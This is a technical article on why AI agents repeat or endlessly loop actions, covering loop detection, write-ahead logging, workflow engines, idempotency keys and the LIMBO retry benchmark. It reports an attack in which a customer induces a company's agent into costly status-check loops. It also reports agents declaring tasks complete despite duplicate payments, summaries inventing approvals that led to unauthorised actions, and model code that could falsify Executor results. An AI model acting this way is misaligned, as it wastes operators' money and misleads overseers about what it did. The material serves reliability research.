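The detection program IAL-Scan examines source code without running it. It builds a graph of which steps can lead to which, including steps that a framework adds implicitly. It then searches for cycles that can keep making expensive calls or adding to the agent's stored text, and checks whether a limit covers each cycle. A turn limit on an inner agent doesn't count if an outer loop can keep restarting that agent.

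Hou and colleagues ran IAL-Scan on 6,549 agent projects written in Python. It found 340 candidates, which a language model narrowed down to 74. Two of the researchers reviewed the 74 by hand, and the team confirmed 68 failures in 47 projects, about 0.7% of those scanned. This is probably an underestimate, since checking extra warnings from two other AI-based methods revealed seven failures that IAL-Scan had missed.

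All 68 failures lacked a strong limit. In 28, a tool's result controlled whether the agent tried again, and in 26 the model's output decided when to stop. Hou and colleagues also list "agent tool reentry" as a cause in 17 cases, but they looked for missing limits and did not test whether a second call relied on stale state, so this is not a count of reentrancy in the smart-contract sense. The main danger was cost, which they identified in 65 of the 68. The findings show what the code allows and do not measure how often these agents actually ran out of control.

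One of the failures was in a project called Bisheng. Its code calls a model and, whenever the model outputs a web search request, adds the request to the message history and calls the model again. The loop ends only when the model outputs no more requests. The history is never stale, because each request is added before the next model call. The loop can still run too long because no code uses the history to decide when to stop it.

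A call counter would stop a loop in which each call finishes before the next begins, whether the harness adds one before or after each call. If the harness allows three calls and counts every attempt, including failures, the count is 3 when the model proposes a fourth. The order matters when calls are nested. If the harness adds one only after a call returns, the count is still zero when each nested call starts, and the limit never applies.

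Another kind of loop can occur when the model writes a program that calls several tools, instead of choosing them one at a time. If the program fails, the model reads the error, revises the program and runs it again, until it succeeds or the harness reaches a retry limit. Felendler, Gandhi and colleagues (2026), in *From Tool Orchestration to Code Execution*, tested this design with a tool whose misleading description made every program fail. The agent kept rewriting its code without ever running the database query the user wanted. They argue that calling tools one at a time is safer in this respect, because a person can step in between failed attempts.

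If a program fails partway, the model could repeat a side effect when it writes a replacement. For example, a program might pay the supplier $500 and then crash while formatting a report. In this design, only a program's final result enters the model's context, so the model may write its next program from an error message that doesn't mention the payment. The payment tool could refuse a second payment if it recorded the invoice as paid and checked that record. A note in the failed program's memory would help only if the new program could read it.

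In *OverServe*, Yu, Mamo and colleagues (2026) created loops to show that a customer can make a software company's agent waste the company's money. The agent finishes its real task but keeps checking whether some background work is complete. The loops don't involve stale state, because each check ends normally and returns the true status. That status remains "pending" as long as other updates keep arriving, so the agent checks again.

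On a task that involved creating a channel and posting a message, the number of tool calls rose from 5 to 200, the most the test allowed, in all three repetitions. Across four models and five sets of business tasks, the average increase was about tenfold (a geometric mean of 10.30), ranging from about fourfold for Anthropic's Sonnet 5 to nineteenfold for Qwen3.8-27B. The largest increase, on another benchmark, was from 29 requests to about 2,700. The agents still passed the checks on their original tasks. Yu and colleagues selected the tasks and simulated the background work, so these figures give little indication of the average cost to a real company.

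A separate test kept the request the same and varied the background work. With no new updates, the agent made 5 calls. When ten updates arrived and then stopped, it made 37 calls and finished normally. With continuing updates, it reached that test's limit of 40 turns. The agent was responding to accurate, current information. A limit on the number of checks would have stopped it, but recording each check in advance would not have, because checking again is a sensible response to "pending".

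### The cases compared

An agent can also repeat an action without nesting or an endless loop, in two ways. Kalappurackal Mansoor and colleagues warn that retrying after a lost reply can duplicate an action that has already taken effect. And according to *ACRFence* (Zheng, Yang and colleagues, 2026), after a harness restores an agent to an earlier point, the model may write a slightly different request for something it has already done, and the service treats that request as new.

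The table applies the four features to each case. The last column shows where, if anywhere, the system would check a record it had updated before acting.

| Case | Control passes outside | Outside party can cause a new call | First operation unfinished | Second relies on stale state | Where a record updated first would be consulted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Withdrawal from the faulty Fund | Yes | Yes, directly | Yes | Yes | In every withdrawal |
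| Tool that calls the model while running | Yes | Yes, through the model's choice | Yes | Yes, if the tool updates its record last | In the tool's code, if it checks |
| MCP call sent again with requested input | Yes | Yes, by asking for input | The call has ended, but the payment process may not have | Yes, if the server has lost track of its progress | In the server's code, if it keeps a record |
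| Loop without a limit | Yes | Only through a result that prompts another call | No | Not necessarily | In the harness, if it checks a count, but the order barely matters |
| Program rewritten after an error | Yes | Only through the error | The program has stopped partway | Possibly, if the error omits completed steps | In the new program or the tools it calls, if they check |
| Repeated status checks | Yes | Only through the reported status | No | No | Nowhere that would prevent another check |
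| Retry after a lost reply | Yes | No, the agent's side decides to retry | Possibly, if there is a late commit | Yes, if the record omits an action that took effect | In the harness or the model's context, if either checks before retrying |
| Repeat after a restore | Yes | No, the restore leads to it | Possibly | Yes, if the restored state predates the action | In a record that the restore leaves intact, if something checks it |

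## What does recording an action before taking it achieve?

The corrected Fund contract sets a caller's share to zero before it pays her. A harness could likewise write an entry in its durable record before it sends a supplier $500. If the harness crashes between the two steps, the result depends on whether the entry reads "paid" or "about to pay".

### Write-ahead logging

LibreTexts' *All-Or-Nothing Atomicity II*, a chapter from a computer systems textbook, explains how databases survive crashes partway through an update. The standard method is write-ahead logging, in which the database logs each change before making it. Suppose a bank's database moves $500 from one account to another. Before overwriting either balance, it appends an entry to a log in durable storage. The entry identifies the transfer and contains instructions for making the change and for reversing it. A later entry records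 whether the transfer committed or aborted. After a crash, a recovery program reads the log, completes the transfers that committed and reverses the others.

The order matters because overwriting a balance destroys the old value. If the database changed the balance first and crashed before logging the change, the recovery program would have no systematic way to find or reverse it.

The recovery program's instructions normally set a balance to a fixed value, such as $1,500, so carrying one out twice does no harm. If it's unclear whether the database had already carried out an instruction, the program can repeat it. A harness can't recover in the same way, because repeating a $500 payment sends another $500, and it usually can't reverse the payment either. According to LibreTexts, designers would not normally specify an undo for an action that is visible to the outside world, such as opening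 a cash drawer or firing a missile.

A harness can still follow the log's method. It writes a durable entry for the intended payment, sends the payment, and then writes a second entry for the outcome.

### A crash between the two steps

The table shows what happens to the $500 payment if the harness crashes partway through and restarts. The "about to pay" method appears twice because the crash can happen before or after the payment.

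| Method | Record after the crash | Supplier has | What the harness does if it trusts the record | Final total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pay, then record "paid" | No entry | $500 | Pays | $1,000 |
| Record "paid", then pay | "Paid" | $0 | Doesn't pay | $0 |
| Record "about to pay", pay, record "paid"; crash before paying | "About to pay" | $0 | Has to find out | $500 if it finds out correctly |
| Record "about to pay", pay, record "paid"; crash after paying | "About to pay" | $500 | Has to find out | $500 if it finds out correctly |

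An agent that crashes between paying and recording the payment may pay again when it restarts, while one that records "paid" first may crash before paying and never pay. In both cases the record is wrong and shows no sign of a problem. An "about to pay" entry with no outcome is accurate whether the crash came before or after the payment, but a person or program still has to find out whether the payment went through.

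To see what the two entries contribute, write $I$ for the set of payments with an "about to pay" entry, $E$ for those that took effect, and $D$ for those with a "paid" entry. If the harness always follows the order and writes "paid" only after a confirmation, then

$$D \subseteq E \subseteq I.$$

After a crash, the harness can skip every payment in $D$ and needs to investigate only those in $I$ but not in $D$. If it makes one call at a time and has no earlier timeouts to resolve, there is at most one such payment. A harness that records only after paying has no $I$, so a payment missing from $D$ could mean that the agent never tried to pay or that the supplier already has the money.

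The first entry can also preserve the exact request, including any idempotency key, so that the harness can resend it unchanged.

### The missing revert

Setting the share to zero in Fund before sending the payment is equivalent to recording "paid" first. For an agent that pays suppliers, this order risks leaving a supplier unpaid, because the payment could fail after it was recorded. Fund avoids this risk because a failed payment also reverts the early entry. A harness that copied only the contract's order would record the payment early but wouldn't undo the record if the payment failed.

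Systems that recover from crashes face a similar difficulty. *A Survey of Rollback-Recovery Protocols in Message-Passing Systems* (Elnozahy, Alvisi and colleagues, 2002) covers methods for restarting a crashed program from a saved state. A restart can roll back the program's own memory, but it can't undo a printed character or retrieve cash that a machine has dispensed. Before sending any output to the outside world, the system must therefore ensure that it can recover the state it was in when it sent the output, a requirement known as the output commit problem.

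For an agent, that state includes the model's decision to pay. If the harness pays, crashes and restarts from a point before the decision, the model must decide again and may word the payment differently. The survey describes log-based methods that avoid a fresh decision by recording every event that might turn out differently on a second run. Pessimistic logging saves each record to durable storage before anyone outside the program can see the event's effects. Optimistic logging saves the records in the background while the program continues, which is faster but makes recovery more complicated.

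*Optimistic recovery in a distributed processing system*, a patent from the 1980s, describes optimistic logging, in which computers can exchange messages with each other before logging them. But a message can leave the system only when every earlier message it depends on is in durable storage. The same applies to an acknowledgement sent to an input device, since that also leaves the system.

Elnozahy and colleagues note that programs also commonly save each message from outside before processing it, because the sender may be unable to reproduce it. A harness would therefore save the payment receipt before showing it to the model.

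Solving the output commit problem ensures that, after a crash, the agent's system still has a record of the decision to send $500. The system may still be unable to determine whether the supplier received the money.

### Resolving the doubt

Xu (2026) tested how much a log contributes on its own in *Idempotency Is Not Recovery*. Xu's agent runtime, a kind of harness, marks each action as in progress in a durable ledger, sends it with an idempotency key, then records its completion. After a crash, the runtime checks with the receiving system whether the action took effect. This is called reconciliation. The receiving system was a test program that could add alerts, update tickets and change case statuses.

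In 100 trials, Xu crashed the runtime after an action had taken effect but before the ledger recorded its completion. The full runtime resolved all 100 cases. Without reconciliation, it left all 100 in doubt, although it repeated none of the actions. The results were the same on Windows and Linux.

Xu also tested a version that kept the keys but not the ledger's entries. It repeated no actions in 300 trials either, but in another 300 it recovered correctly only 200 times, while the full runtime recovered correctly in all 300. The keys, which the receiving system checked, therefore seem to have prevented the duplicates, while the ledger helped the runtime determine what had happened. Xu removed several parts of the ledger together, so the experiment can't show which of them mattered.

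The full runtime completed about 3 actions per second on Windows and 42 on Linux, roughly a seventh of the simplest version's rate. Logging accounts for only part of the slowdown, since the full runtime also sealed its evidence against tampering. When Xu made writes to the evidence store fail, the runtime left 75 of 100 actions unresolved because it doesn't mark an action complete without evidence. The trials reused 96 saved model responses from 24 cases instead of calling a model, which would have taken up much of the time in a working agent.

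Other designs also leave actions with unknown outcomes to a later check. *Agent libOS* (2026) describes a runtime that blocks automatic repetition of such an action until reconciliation supplies enough evidence. The harness in *L3M* (2026) stores its records before anything they authorise leaves the process. *L3M* acknowledges that after a crash between an action and the record of its result, the provider may still have to reconcile the call or retry it idempotently.

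Pan is more optimistic in another blog post, *Write-Ahead Logging for AI Agents*, which claims that logging makes side effects happen exactly once because the log shows which tool calls succeeded. The log does show this for calls with an outcome entry. But if the harness crashes after charging a customer and before writing that entry, it can't determine from the log alone whether to charge the customer again.

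### LogAct

Researchers at Meta built an entire agent around a log that it must write to before acting. Balakrishnan, Bharambe and colleagues (2026), in *LogAct*, replace the usual loop with a set of components that communicate through a durable, append-only log called the AgentBus. Each component waits for certain types of entry, does its work and appends an entry of its own. The $500 payment would pass through four stages:

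1. **Inferring.** A component called the Driver sends the user's request to the model. It appends the model's output to the log, together with an intention to pay the supplier $500.
2. **Voting.** Voters, which can be fixed rules or other models, check the intention and append votes for or against it.
3. **Deciding.** The Decider reads the votes and appends a commit or an abort.
4. **Executing.** After a commit, the Executor sends the payment and appends the result, which the Driver gives to the model. After an abort, the Driver returns to the model without executing anything.

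These stages produce six types of entry: inference outputs, intentions, votes, commits, aborts and results. Two more types come from outside the loop. Mail entries carry messages from users and other agents, including the original request, and policy entries change the rules for voting and deciding. Each component may append only certain types. The Executor runs code written by the model, so it isn't allowed to append commits, which would let it approve its own next action.

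The Executor may act only when the intention and the required votes are in the log. In normal operation, the log contains at most one unfinished intention, so a recovering agent knows which one to check.

Logging added little to the running time in a simple test, where an agent wrote, compiled and ran a short program. The task took about 30 seconds, most of it spent waiting for the model. The log was about 80 kilobytes, 70 of which were the harness's standing instructions.

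#### Recovery

The Driver's state is the conversation with the model. Because the log contains the model's outputs, a restarted Driver can rebuild the conversation exactly, without calling the model again. If two Drivers ran at once, each might propose its own $500 payment. To prevent this, a new Driver starts by appending an entry that claims the role, and the other components ignore any intention the old Driver appends after that entry.

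Balakrishnan and colleagues aim for at-most-once execution, because an Executor that recovered by replaying the log could send the payment again. A restarted Executor appends a special result, which the Driver passes to the model. The model then proposes actions for reading the log, inspecting the environment and, if necessary, finishing or undoing the interrupted work. These proposals go through the same voting and deciding stages as any other.

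For the payment, the model would find an approved intention with no recorded result and could look up the supplier in the payment service. This works only if the service supports that lookup and returns up-to-date information. The old Executor may also still be running behind a broken network connection, so the new Executor has to block the old one's access to outside services, or those services have to tolerate duplicate requests.

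In a test of this recovery method, an agent computed a checksum (a short code that identifies a file's contents) for each of 2,000 folders. The researchers repeated the task until the eighth run was unusually slow, then killed that run after 1,184 folders. They told a second agent that it was recovering from a crash and asked it to redo the last intention, ideally without repeating work, and to fix any obvious cause of the slowness.

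The recovery agent read the output file, counted 1,184 lines and worked out that 816 folders remained. It also saw from the logged code that the first agent had listed every file in a folder tree and sorted the list, which was slow on a network drive. The recovery agent spent 31 seconds inspecting the log and the output, then switched to a faster method and finished the remaining folders in 0.36 seconds.

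The recovery agent learned from the log what work was intended, and from the output file how much of it was complete. The same method suits a payment, but this test was much easier because the output file was a complete, readable record of finished work and computing a checksum twice would have done no harm. It was also a single run. Balakrishnan and colleagues say they can't guarantee that recovery led by a model will reach a clean state.

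Such recoveries call for caution. *Agent Recovery Gone Wrong* (2026) examined recorded runs in which an agent continued after part of an action had taken effect. About one in four of these continuations left the outside system in a state that violated the task.

#### Why older methods need changes

Balakrishnan and colleagues explain why they didn't simply adopt an existing recovery method. Write-ahead logging requires structured changes with known instructions for redoing and undoing them, whereas an agent's action can be any program that the model writes. Checkpointing requires a system that can save and restore its state, but nobody can return a payment service to an earlier state for a single agent.

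In state machine replication, another common method, several machines each hold a complete copy of the state and execute the same commands in the same order, so that one can replace another. This requires commands with predictable results and state that can be copied. An agent meets neither requirement, because the model may answer differently each time and the supplier's bank account can't be copied.

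Their last comparison is with durable workflow engines, which record the steps of a long-running program so that it can continue after a crash. They argue that these engines require developers to lay out the steps in advance and write a compensating action for each one, while an agent's model chooses its steps as it goes.

### Workflow engines that reuse recorded results

Balakrishnan and colleagues give the company Temporal as an example. Its engine separates a program into a workflow, which decides what to do next, and activities, which do the outside work, such as sending a payment. The engine keeps an ordered log of each run, called the Event History.

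If the machine running the workflow crashes, Temporal waits for a timeout, by default 10 seconds, and assigns the work to another machine. That machine runs the workflow code again from the beginning with the original input. When the code requests an activity whose result is already in the history, the engine supplies the stored result instead of running the activity again. The workflow soon reaches the point of the crash without repeating any payment it had recorded as complete.

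A developer can also run each model call as an activity. A replay then returns the model's stored answer word for word, so the agent doesn't reconsider a payment it has already made. *Tracking State Footprints* (2026) proposes logging every agent's model outputs and tool responses this way. It also proposes giving each tool call an idempotency key derived from the task's identifier.

Balakrishnan and colleagues' objection therefore seems too strong about control flow. The developer doesn't need to know the steps in advance, because the workflow can be the agent loop itself, with its next step depending on the model's recorded output. Compensating actions are harder, since a developer can't write one for a step the model hasn't generated yet.

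Replay works only if the workflow code is deterministic. Mistral AI's documentation gives the example of code that reads the clock or generates a random number. On a second run, the code may get a different value and request steps that don't match the history, which makes the workflow fail. Developers must put such operations in activities so that the engine can store their results.

Activities have to be safe to repeat. Temporal's *Activity Definition* describes a worker that completes an activity but crashes just before reporting it. The history doesn't record the completion, so the engine runs the activity again, and a customer might be charged twice. Temporal therefore recommends making activities idempotent. It also suggests keeping them small, so that a failure in one step doesn't cause earlier steps to run again, although this makes the history longer.

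By default, Temporal runs activities at least once. A developer can get at-most-once execution by disabling retries, according to a reply on the company's forum, *Execution Guarantees of Activities*. Neither setting ensures that the supplier receives exactly $500 if the payment service ignores idempotency keys.

Documentation from AWS, Amazon's cloud computing business, describes a similar choice, which turns on when the engine writes its first entry. In the default mode, the engine begins storing a START record and immediately runs the step without waiting. If an interruption prevents the step from completing, the engine runs it again, so the mode is safe only for idempotent operations. In the at-most-once mode, the engine waits for confirmation that the START record is in storage before it runs the step. (The limit applies to each retry, so a retry could still repeat the payment.)

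Write-ahead logging requires the harness to wait until storage confirms the "about to pay" entry before sending the money. If the harness sends the money sooner, a crash can leave a payment with no entry.

### Harness records and model notes

With a harness record, ordinary code writes and checks the entry, and the payment request can't be sent until that code has run. Telling the model to write a note in its context before each payment would be simpler, but it would rely on the model to write the note and later act on it.

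Models don't reliably follow such instructions over a long task. In another LogAct experiment, six agents added type annotations to a large codebase. Balakrishnan and colleagues found that agents typically stopped following the prompt's rules for sharing information as their contexts filled with task details. They don't report how often this happened.

Even if the model writes the note, compaction may remove it or weaken its influence. *Slipstream* (2026) gives examples from real agent runs. In one, an agent had narrowed a search to three candidates, but the summary dropped the correct one and the agent never found it again.

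*Towards Reliable Context Compression for Long-Horizon Agents* (Min, Wu and colleagues, 2026) measured how replacing an agent's recent history with a summary affects its next actions in AppWorld, a benchmark in which agents operate simulated applications. At each of 590 compaction points, the experiment restored the same state and let the agent continue for up to five actions with either the history or the summary, for a total of 4,640 continuations. At the first action, agents with the summary had about 11 more blocked or failed actions per 100 continuations than agents with the history. They also repeated earlier calls more often, especially from the second action onward. These repeats include harmless lookups, so they don't measure the rate of duplicate payments.

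In a related test, Min and colleagues compared the agent's likely next actions under different contexts with those under the full history. The average difference was 0.149 when they kept recent events word for word, 0.233 when they summarised them, and 0.289 when they left them out. The summary therefore preserved only about 40% of the influence that recent events had when kept word for word. A note reading "about to pay $500" could survive compaction and still have less effect on what the agent does next.

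Saving notes to a file doesn't help if the agent never opens it. *Wait...what was I doing?* (2026), a study of compaction in coding agents, points out that an agent that doesn't know what is missing from its context has little reason to look for it. Some harnesses therefore tell the model that a summary has replaced the earlier conversation.

Summaries can also introduce things that never happened. Min and Chen (2026), in *Prune the Summary, Not the History*, studied summaries from OpenClaw, an agent system, and found no source for 67.7% of the items listed as unfinished work. This is an upper bound, because their automatic judge tended to reject items that had a source. They also traced 35 failed runs to the action responsible, and in 29 of them the agent was carrying out a specific entry in the summary. No tool output supported 22 of those entries, and tool output contradicted another three.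 An invented to-do item to pay the supplier could cause a second payment in the same way.

False approvals are rarer but can lead directly to unauthorised actions. Chu (2026), in *When Do Summaries Become Instructions?*, tested small models on simulated office and coding tasks with a ledger of what the agent was allowed to do. In fresh test runs, about 0.1% of one model's summaries and 1.3% of another's included an approval that the ledger didn't support. Some of these approvals had once existed but had been withdrawn. When Chu replaced the false sentences with neutral text and restarted the agents from the same point, unauthorised actions fell from 24 to 7 in 120 runs, and from 17 to 11 in a later set of 48. The size of the effect is uncertain because Chu decided to combine the runs in the first comparison after seeing the results.

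Showing the model the correct record may not be enough. When Chu planted a false approval in a summary and added the true permissions below it, the correction only partly overrode the false approval. A harness that checks its own record before sending a payment doesn't depend on which statement the model acts on.

The agent's final report is also a poor substitute for a log. In Li's experiments, 1,279 episodes contained at least one duplicate action. The agent reported the task as completed in 90% of these episodes, and in 80% it also listed no action as uncertain, so a reader of those reports would have had no reason to check for a second payment.

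These compaction studies show that notes in the context can disappear, lose influence or be false. None of them measured how often a model told to record a payment before making it still paid twice.

A harness record can be wrong too. It covers only actions that pass through the harness, so a program that the model runs on its own could pay the supplier without leaving an entry. Balakrishnan and colleagues also warn that code written by the model could alter the Executor and make it report false results. Finding the error would then require checking the log against the environment.

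## How often do agents repeat an action after an unclear failure, and what prevents it?

When a restarted harness finds an "about to pay" entry with no outcome, or a model receives "timed out" instead of a receipt, the harness or model has to decide whether to send the $500 again. Li, a researcher at Microsoft, studied this decision in 25,930 test episodes in a simulated workplace called LIMBO. The results depended largely on whether a read-back could show what had happened to the first request. The best models almost never repeated an action when it could, but they did so more than half the time when it couldn't.

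### How LIMBO works

LIMBO simulates six services: social media, billing, support tickets, email, database records and software deployment. The agent gets an everyday office task that uses several of them, such as charging two or three customers for an invoice and emailing the finance team. Every task ends with an instruction to perform each action exactly once. Besides using the services' tools, the agent can wait, ask a human operator for help, or finish with a report that lists any actions it is unsure about. A program plays the operator and gives a correct answer after 15 simulated minutes.

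In most episodes, LIMBO attaches one of twelve faults to a chosen request. Eight of them leave the agent with an unclear or misleading response:

| What happens to the request | What the agent sees | How to get exactly one effect |
|---|---|---|
| It never takes effect (two faults) | Timeout or server error | Check, then resend |
| It takes effect but the reply goes missing or wrongly reports an error (two faults) | Timeout or server error | Check, then don't resend |
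| It takes effect later, after 90 seconds or after 40 seconds to 2 hours (two faults) | Timeout | Resend with the same idempotency key |
| Half of a batch takes effect | Timeout | Check, then send only the missing half |
| The network delivers it twice | Success | Send a key with the first request |

The other four faults are clear errors, such as a rate limit, after which the request has had no effect.

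LIMBO records effects in a ledger that the agent can't see, so it counts duplicates even if the agent never notices them. It tested nine models from five companies in a simple agent loop, and some of them also in three production harnesses: GitHub's Copilot CLI, Hermes and OpenAI's Codex CLI. Every model got the same faults on the same requests.

Li also checked that the responses didn't reveal whether a timed-out request had taken effect. The agent's first action after the timeout was the same in 87% of pairs of episodes that differed only in whether the request had taken effect. Two runs of the same episode agreed 82% of the time, so the agents evidently couldn't tell the two situations apart.

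### Lost replies, late commits and redelivery

Six of the models were what Li calls frontier models, including GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash. The table shows how often they and two weaker models caused a duplicate. (Li left the ninth model, GPT-4.1, out of the combined figures because it had completed only 87% of its episodes.)

| Fault | Six frontier models | Two weaker models |
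|---|---|---|
| Timeout after the request took effect | 0.5% | 18% |
| Server error after the request took effect | 8% | 47% |
| Late commit, after 90 seconds | 56% | 70% and 71% |
| Redelivery | 74% | 75% each |

The frontier models did well in the first row because they usually checked whether the first request had worked before trying again. After a timeout on a charge, for example, an agent would list the customer's charges, find the new one and continue without charging again. They were also willing to retry. When the request had never taken effect, agents completed the task in 99% of episodes and caused duplicates in only 0.6%.

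When an action commits late, an agent that checks for it before retrying finds nothing, because the action has not yet taken effect. In one episode, Claude Opus 5.5 had to announce a software release on a simulated LinkedIn. The post timed out, so the agent listed the recent posts, saw no announcement and posted it again. The first post then appeared, 90 seconds after the agent had sent it. The agent reported the task as completed. In the same situation, GPT-6 Astra asked the operator and ended up with one post. Astra had the lowest rate of late-commit duplicates, at 25%, and Grok 4.7 had the highest of the frontier models, at 72%.

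Agents that waited before resending often allowed for the delay in search results but not for the delay before the action took effect. For example, if an email request times out at 0 seconds and takes effect at 90 seconds, the 120-second lag in LIMBO's email search means the email appears there only at 210 seconds. An agent that waits the documented 120 seconds finds nothing and sends the email again. All 123 late-commit episodes in which the agent waited at least a minute before resending ended in a duplicate.

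When a request is redelivered, the agent sees only a success, so it has no reason to check. The rates were nearly identical across the frontier models, probably because they depended on which requests could safely arrive twice and very little on what the model did.

A statistical breakdown supports this division. For faults that a read-back could resolve, the model accounted for 53% of the explained variation in duplicates, and the service's terms, such as whether it accepted keys, accounted for 30%. For late commits and redelivery, those terms accounted for 81% and the model for 8%. The harness mattered little in either case, with duplicate rates of 26% in the simple loop and between 27% and 30% in the three production harnesses.

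Letting agents check whether a request took effect could make duplicates more likely. When a request was unsafe to repeat and its effect might already exist or still arrive, frontier models duplicated it in 28% of episodes if the service had an up-to-date lookup and in 31% if the lookup lagged. Without a lookup, they duplicated it in 13% of episodes, because they asked the operator in the other 87%. A workplace without such a reliable operator might not see this lower rate.

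### Instructions and final reports

Li repeated some of the episodes with six models after removing the sentence that asked for each action to happen exactly once. For faults that a read-back could resolve, the duplicate rate rose from 12% to 22%. Most of the increase came from the weaker models, whose rate rose from 29% to 51%, while the frontier models' rate rose from 4% to 7%. The rate for late commits rose from 58% to 71%, and the rate for redelivery hardly changed. The 0.5% figure therefore applies to frontier models that were given the exactly-once instruction, which many real tasks won't include.

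Accurate documentation also reduced duplicates. When Li removed all mention of delays and consistency from the tool descriptions, duplicates rose from 22% to 34% in a matched set of episodes. Adding a warning that a request was unsafe to repeat made no clear difference (24%).

Agents reported the task as completed in 90% of the episodes with duplicates. They also didn't seem to take more care when a request was irreversible, such as sending an email. After an unclear failure, they repeated irreversible requests without checking in 9.6% of episodes, compared with 6.3% for reversible ones, although this difference could be due to chance.

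### Why checking can't always work

Li proves that no amount of checking can guarantee that an action takes effect exactly once unless there is a known limit on how late a request can arrive. Without that limit, even better models could produce late-commit duplicates.

The proof compares two situations that look the same to the agent. In one, the payment request never takes effect, and in the other, it takes effect 90 seconds after the timeout. In both, the service has no idempotency keys and its lookup has no delay.

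| Time after the timeout | Request never takes effect | Request takes effect late | What the agent sees in both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 s | The request is gone | The request is still in progress | Timeout |
| 30 s | No payment | No payment yet | An empty read-back |
| 40 s | The retry pays $500 | The retry pays $500 | Success |
| 90 s | Nothing happens | The original pays another $500 | Nothing, unless it checks again |
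| Total | $500 | $1,000 | |

In the first situation, the agent can finish the task only by paying again, so any policy that reliably finishes must send a second payment at some point, here at 40 seconds. Up to then, the agent has seen the same things in both situations, so it also pays again in the second situation. Checking more often before 40 seconds wouldn't help, since every check would come back empty in both.

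Proposition 1 puts this in general terms. Let $T$ be the time within which a policy is certain to finish the task when the original request never takes effect, $\lambda$ the delay before a payment shows up in a read-back, and $\delta$ the time the original request takes to arrive. The policy is certain to cause a duplicate whenever

$$\delta > T + \lambda.$$

In the example, $T$ is 40 seconds, $\lambda$ is 0 and $\delta$ is 90 seconds. A policy that waits longer has a larger $T$, but it still fails if a request is slow enough.

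An agent can avoid the duplicate by not resending the request, but then it can't guarantee that it will finish the task. In LIMBO, agents that did not resend the request after a late commit produced exactly one effect in 99% of 84 episodes. But an agent that never resends leaves the supplier unpaid whenever the original request is actually lost.

### Waiting for the original request

The proposition allows an agent to rely on checking only if the service guarantees that no request takes effect more than $\Delta$ seconds after the timeout. The agent can then wait $\Delta + \lambda$ seconds, check once and safely decide whether to retry. Li notes that few services publish such a limit.

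Li tested waiting by having the harness hold each repeated request for a set time, check the service, and send the request only if the first one had not taken effect. The table shows how often each policy produced exactly one effect after a late commit, and the average episode length in simulated minutes.

| Policy | Exactly once, 90-second delay | Minutes | Exactly once, delay of 40 seconds to 2 hours | Minutes |
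|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent decides | 39% | 2.9 | 34% | 2.8 |
| Harness waits 1 minute | 43% | 3.2 | 42% | 2.9 |
| Harness waits 2 minutes | 99% | 3.8 | Not tested | |
| Harness waits 5 minutes | 99% | 6.2 | 67% | 6.1 |
| Harness waits 1 hour | Not tested | | 84% | 49.9 |
| Agent decides, every service accepts keys | 91% | 0.9 | 92% | 0.9 |

When every late request arrived after 90 seconds, a two-minute wait was enough. It took less than a minute longer than letting the agent decide and did slightly better than keys. With unpredictable delays, a one-hour wait still failed in 16% of episodes and took about 50 minutes. Li also tested an ideal policy that was given the exact arrival time of each late request. It succeeded 99% of the time but took 19.5 minutes on average, while agents with keys finished in under a minute.

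### Idempotency keys

Idempotency keys let an agent retry safely without knowing what happened to the original request. If the retry at 40 seconds carries the same key as the original, the service pays $500 then and ignores the original when it arrives at 90 seconds.

Li's Proposition 2, outlined earlier for a single payment, shows that resending a request with the same key until the service confirms it gives exactly one effect. This holds whether the original request never takes effect, succeeds but the reply is lost, takes effect late, takes effect only in part, or arrives twice. If a batch stops halfway, the service has to continue from that point when it receives the key again.

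In LIMBO's normal set-up, only billing and one of the social platforms accept keys. Li then changed the services so that every request that was unsafe to repeat could carry one. The tool descriptions explained the new option, and nothing else changed. With four models, the overall duplicate rate fell from 28% to 4%:

| Fault | Duplicates with few keys available | Duplicates with keys available everywhere |
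|---|---|---|
| Timeout after the request took effect | 9% | 4% |
| Server error after the request took effect | 21% | 6% |
| Half of a batch took effect | 25% | 0% |
| Late commit | 61% | 9% |
| Redelivery | 74% | 7% |

The agents attached keys in 98% of these episodes without special instructions. The effect also appeared in other harnesses. In all four harnesses, GPT-5.6 Sol caused duplicates in 35% to 37% of episodes under the normal set-up and in no episodes once keys were available everywhere.

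The few remaining duplicates came from missing or changed keys. After late commits, agents retried a request with its original key 432 times, and none caused a duplicate. In 56 other cases, the first request had no key, and 68% ended in a duplicate because a key added later can't protect an earlier request. In two more cases, the agent made up a new key for the retry, for example by adding "-retry1" to the old one, and both retries caused duplicates. Li recommends that the harness assign one key to each intended action and replace any different key that the model supplies.

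Models don't always keep the key so reliably. *RetryBench* (Liu, Liu and Lu, 2026) tested a single decision after a timeout. The prompt included the original key, a note that the service would ignore a repeated request with that key, and sometimes a second, useless key. GPT-5.6 Luna chose the original key in all 40 decisions when there was no second key, and in 39 of 40 when the prompt labelled the second one "Alternative key string". When the label was "Candidate recovery key", Luna chose the original key only 10 times, retried with the useless key 11 times and left the matter unresolved 19 times.

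Two other GPT-5.6 models, Sol and Terra, chose correctly in all 40 decisions under every wording. The tests covered four software tasks with the models' reasoning turned off, so they show that a misleading label can cause this mistake but not how common it is.

Agents that rewrite their code after an error may have more trouble. *Agent Recovery Gone Wrong* describes a small test in which the model had to give each operation an identifier, and the harness returned the stored result if the model used the same one again. This didn't noticeably reduce harm in 17 episodes, because the model kept issuing new identifiers for the same operation. Forcing every write through the system didn't help either. The same paper reports that another study, *When to Cross the Rubicon*, found changed keys in 29 of 66 recoveries after crashes. (A later section discusses how a harness should derive keys in such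 cases.)

### Retries and records in the harness

Li also tested a harness that retried automatically, as Stripe's software libraries can, up to three times after a timeout or server error. Exactly-once success fell from 72% to 50%, because the harness created the duplicate before the model could check. The mistake was the same for every model, and the strongest scored 51%, about the same as the weakest.

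Li does not test checks-effects-interactions by name. The closest method tested is a guard in the harness that keeps a record of requests with unknown outcomes. If the model tries to repeat one, the guard checks the service and sends the request only if the effect is absent. It also waits out any documented delay in the lookup, adds keys where the service accepts them, and blocks risky repeats that it can't check. As in a contract that follows the ordering rule, the record is in place before a second request can go out, and ordinary code reads it.

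The guard removed all duplicates after lost replies, misleading server errors and half-finished batches. It most helped MAI-Code-1.1-Flash, the weakest of the four models, whose exactly-once success rose from 59% to 76%, about the same as the frontier models. The frontier models gained little because they already checked before retrying.

After late commits, however, the duplicate rate was 68% with the guard and 61% without it. The guard correctly recorded the outcome as unknown, but then relied on a read-back to determine it. The read-back at 30 seconds correctly showed no payment, so the guard allowed the retry. In the Fund contract, by contrast, the early entry determines whether the next withdrawal pays anything. An "unknown" entry would stop the second payment in the same way only if the harness refused to resend while the entry remained, but then a supplier whose payment was really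 lost would go unpaid.

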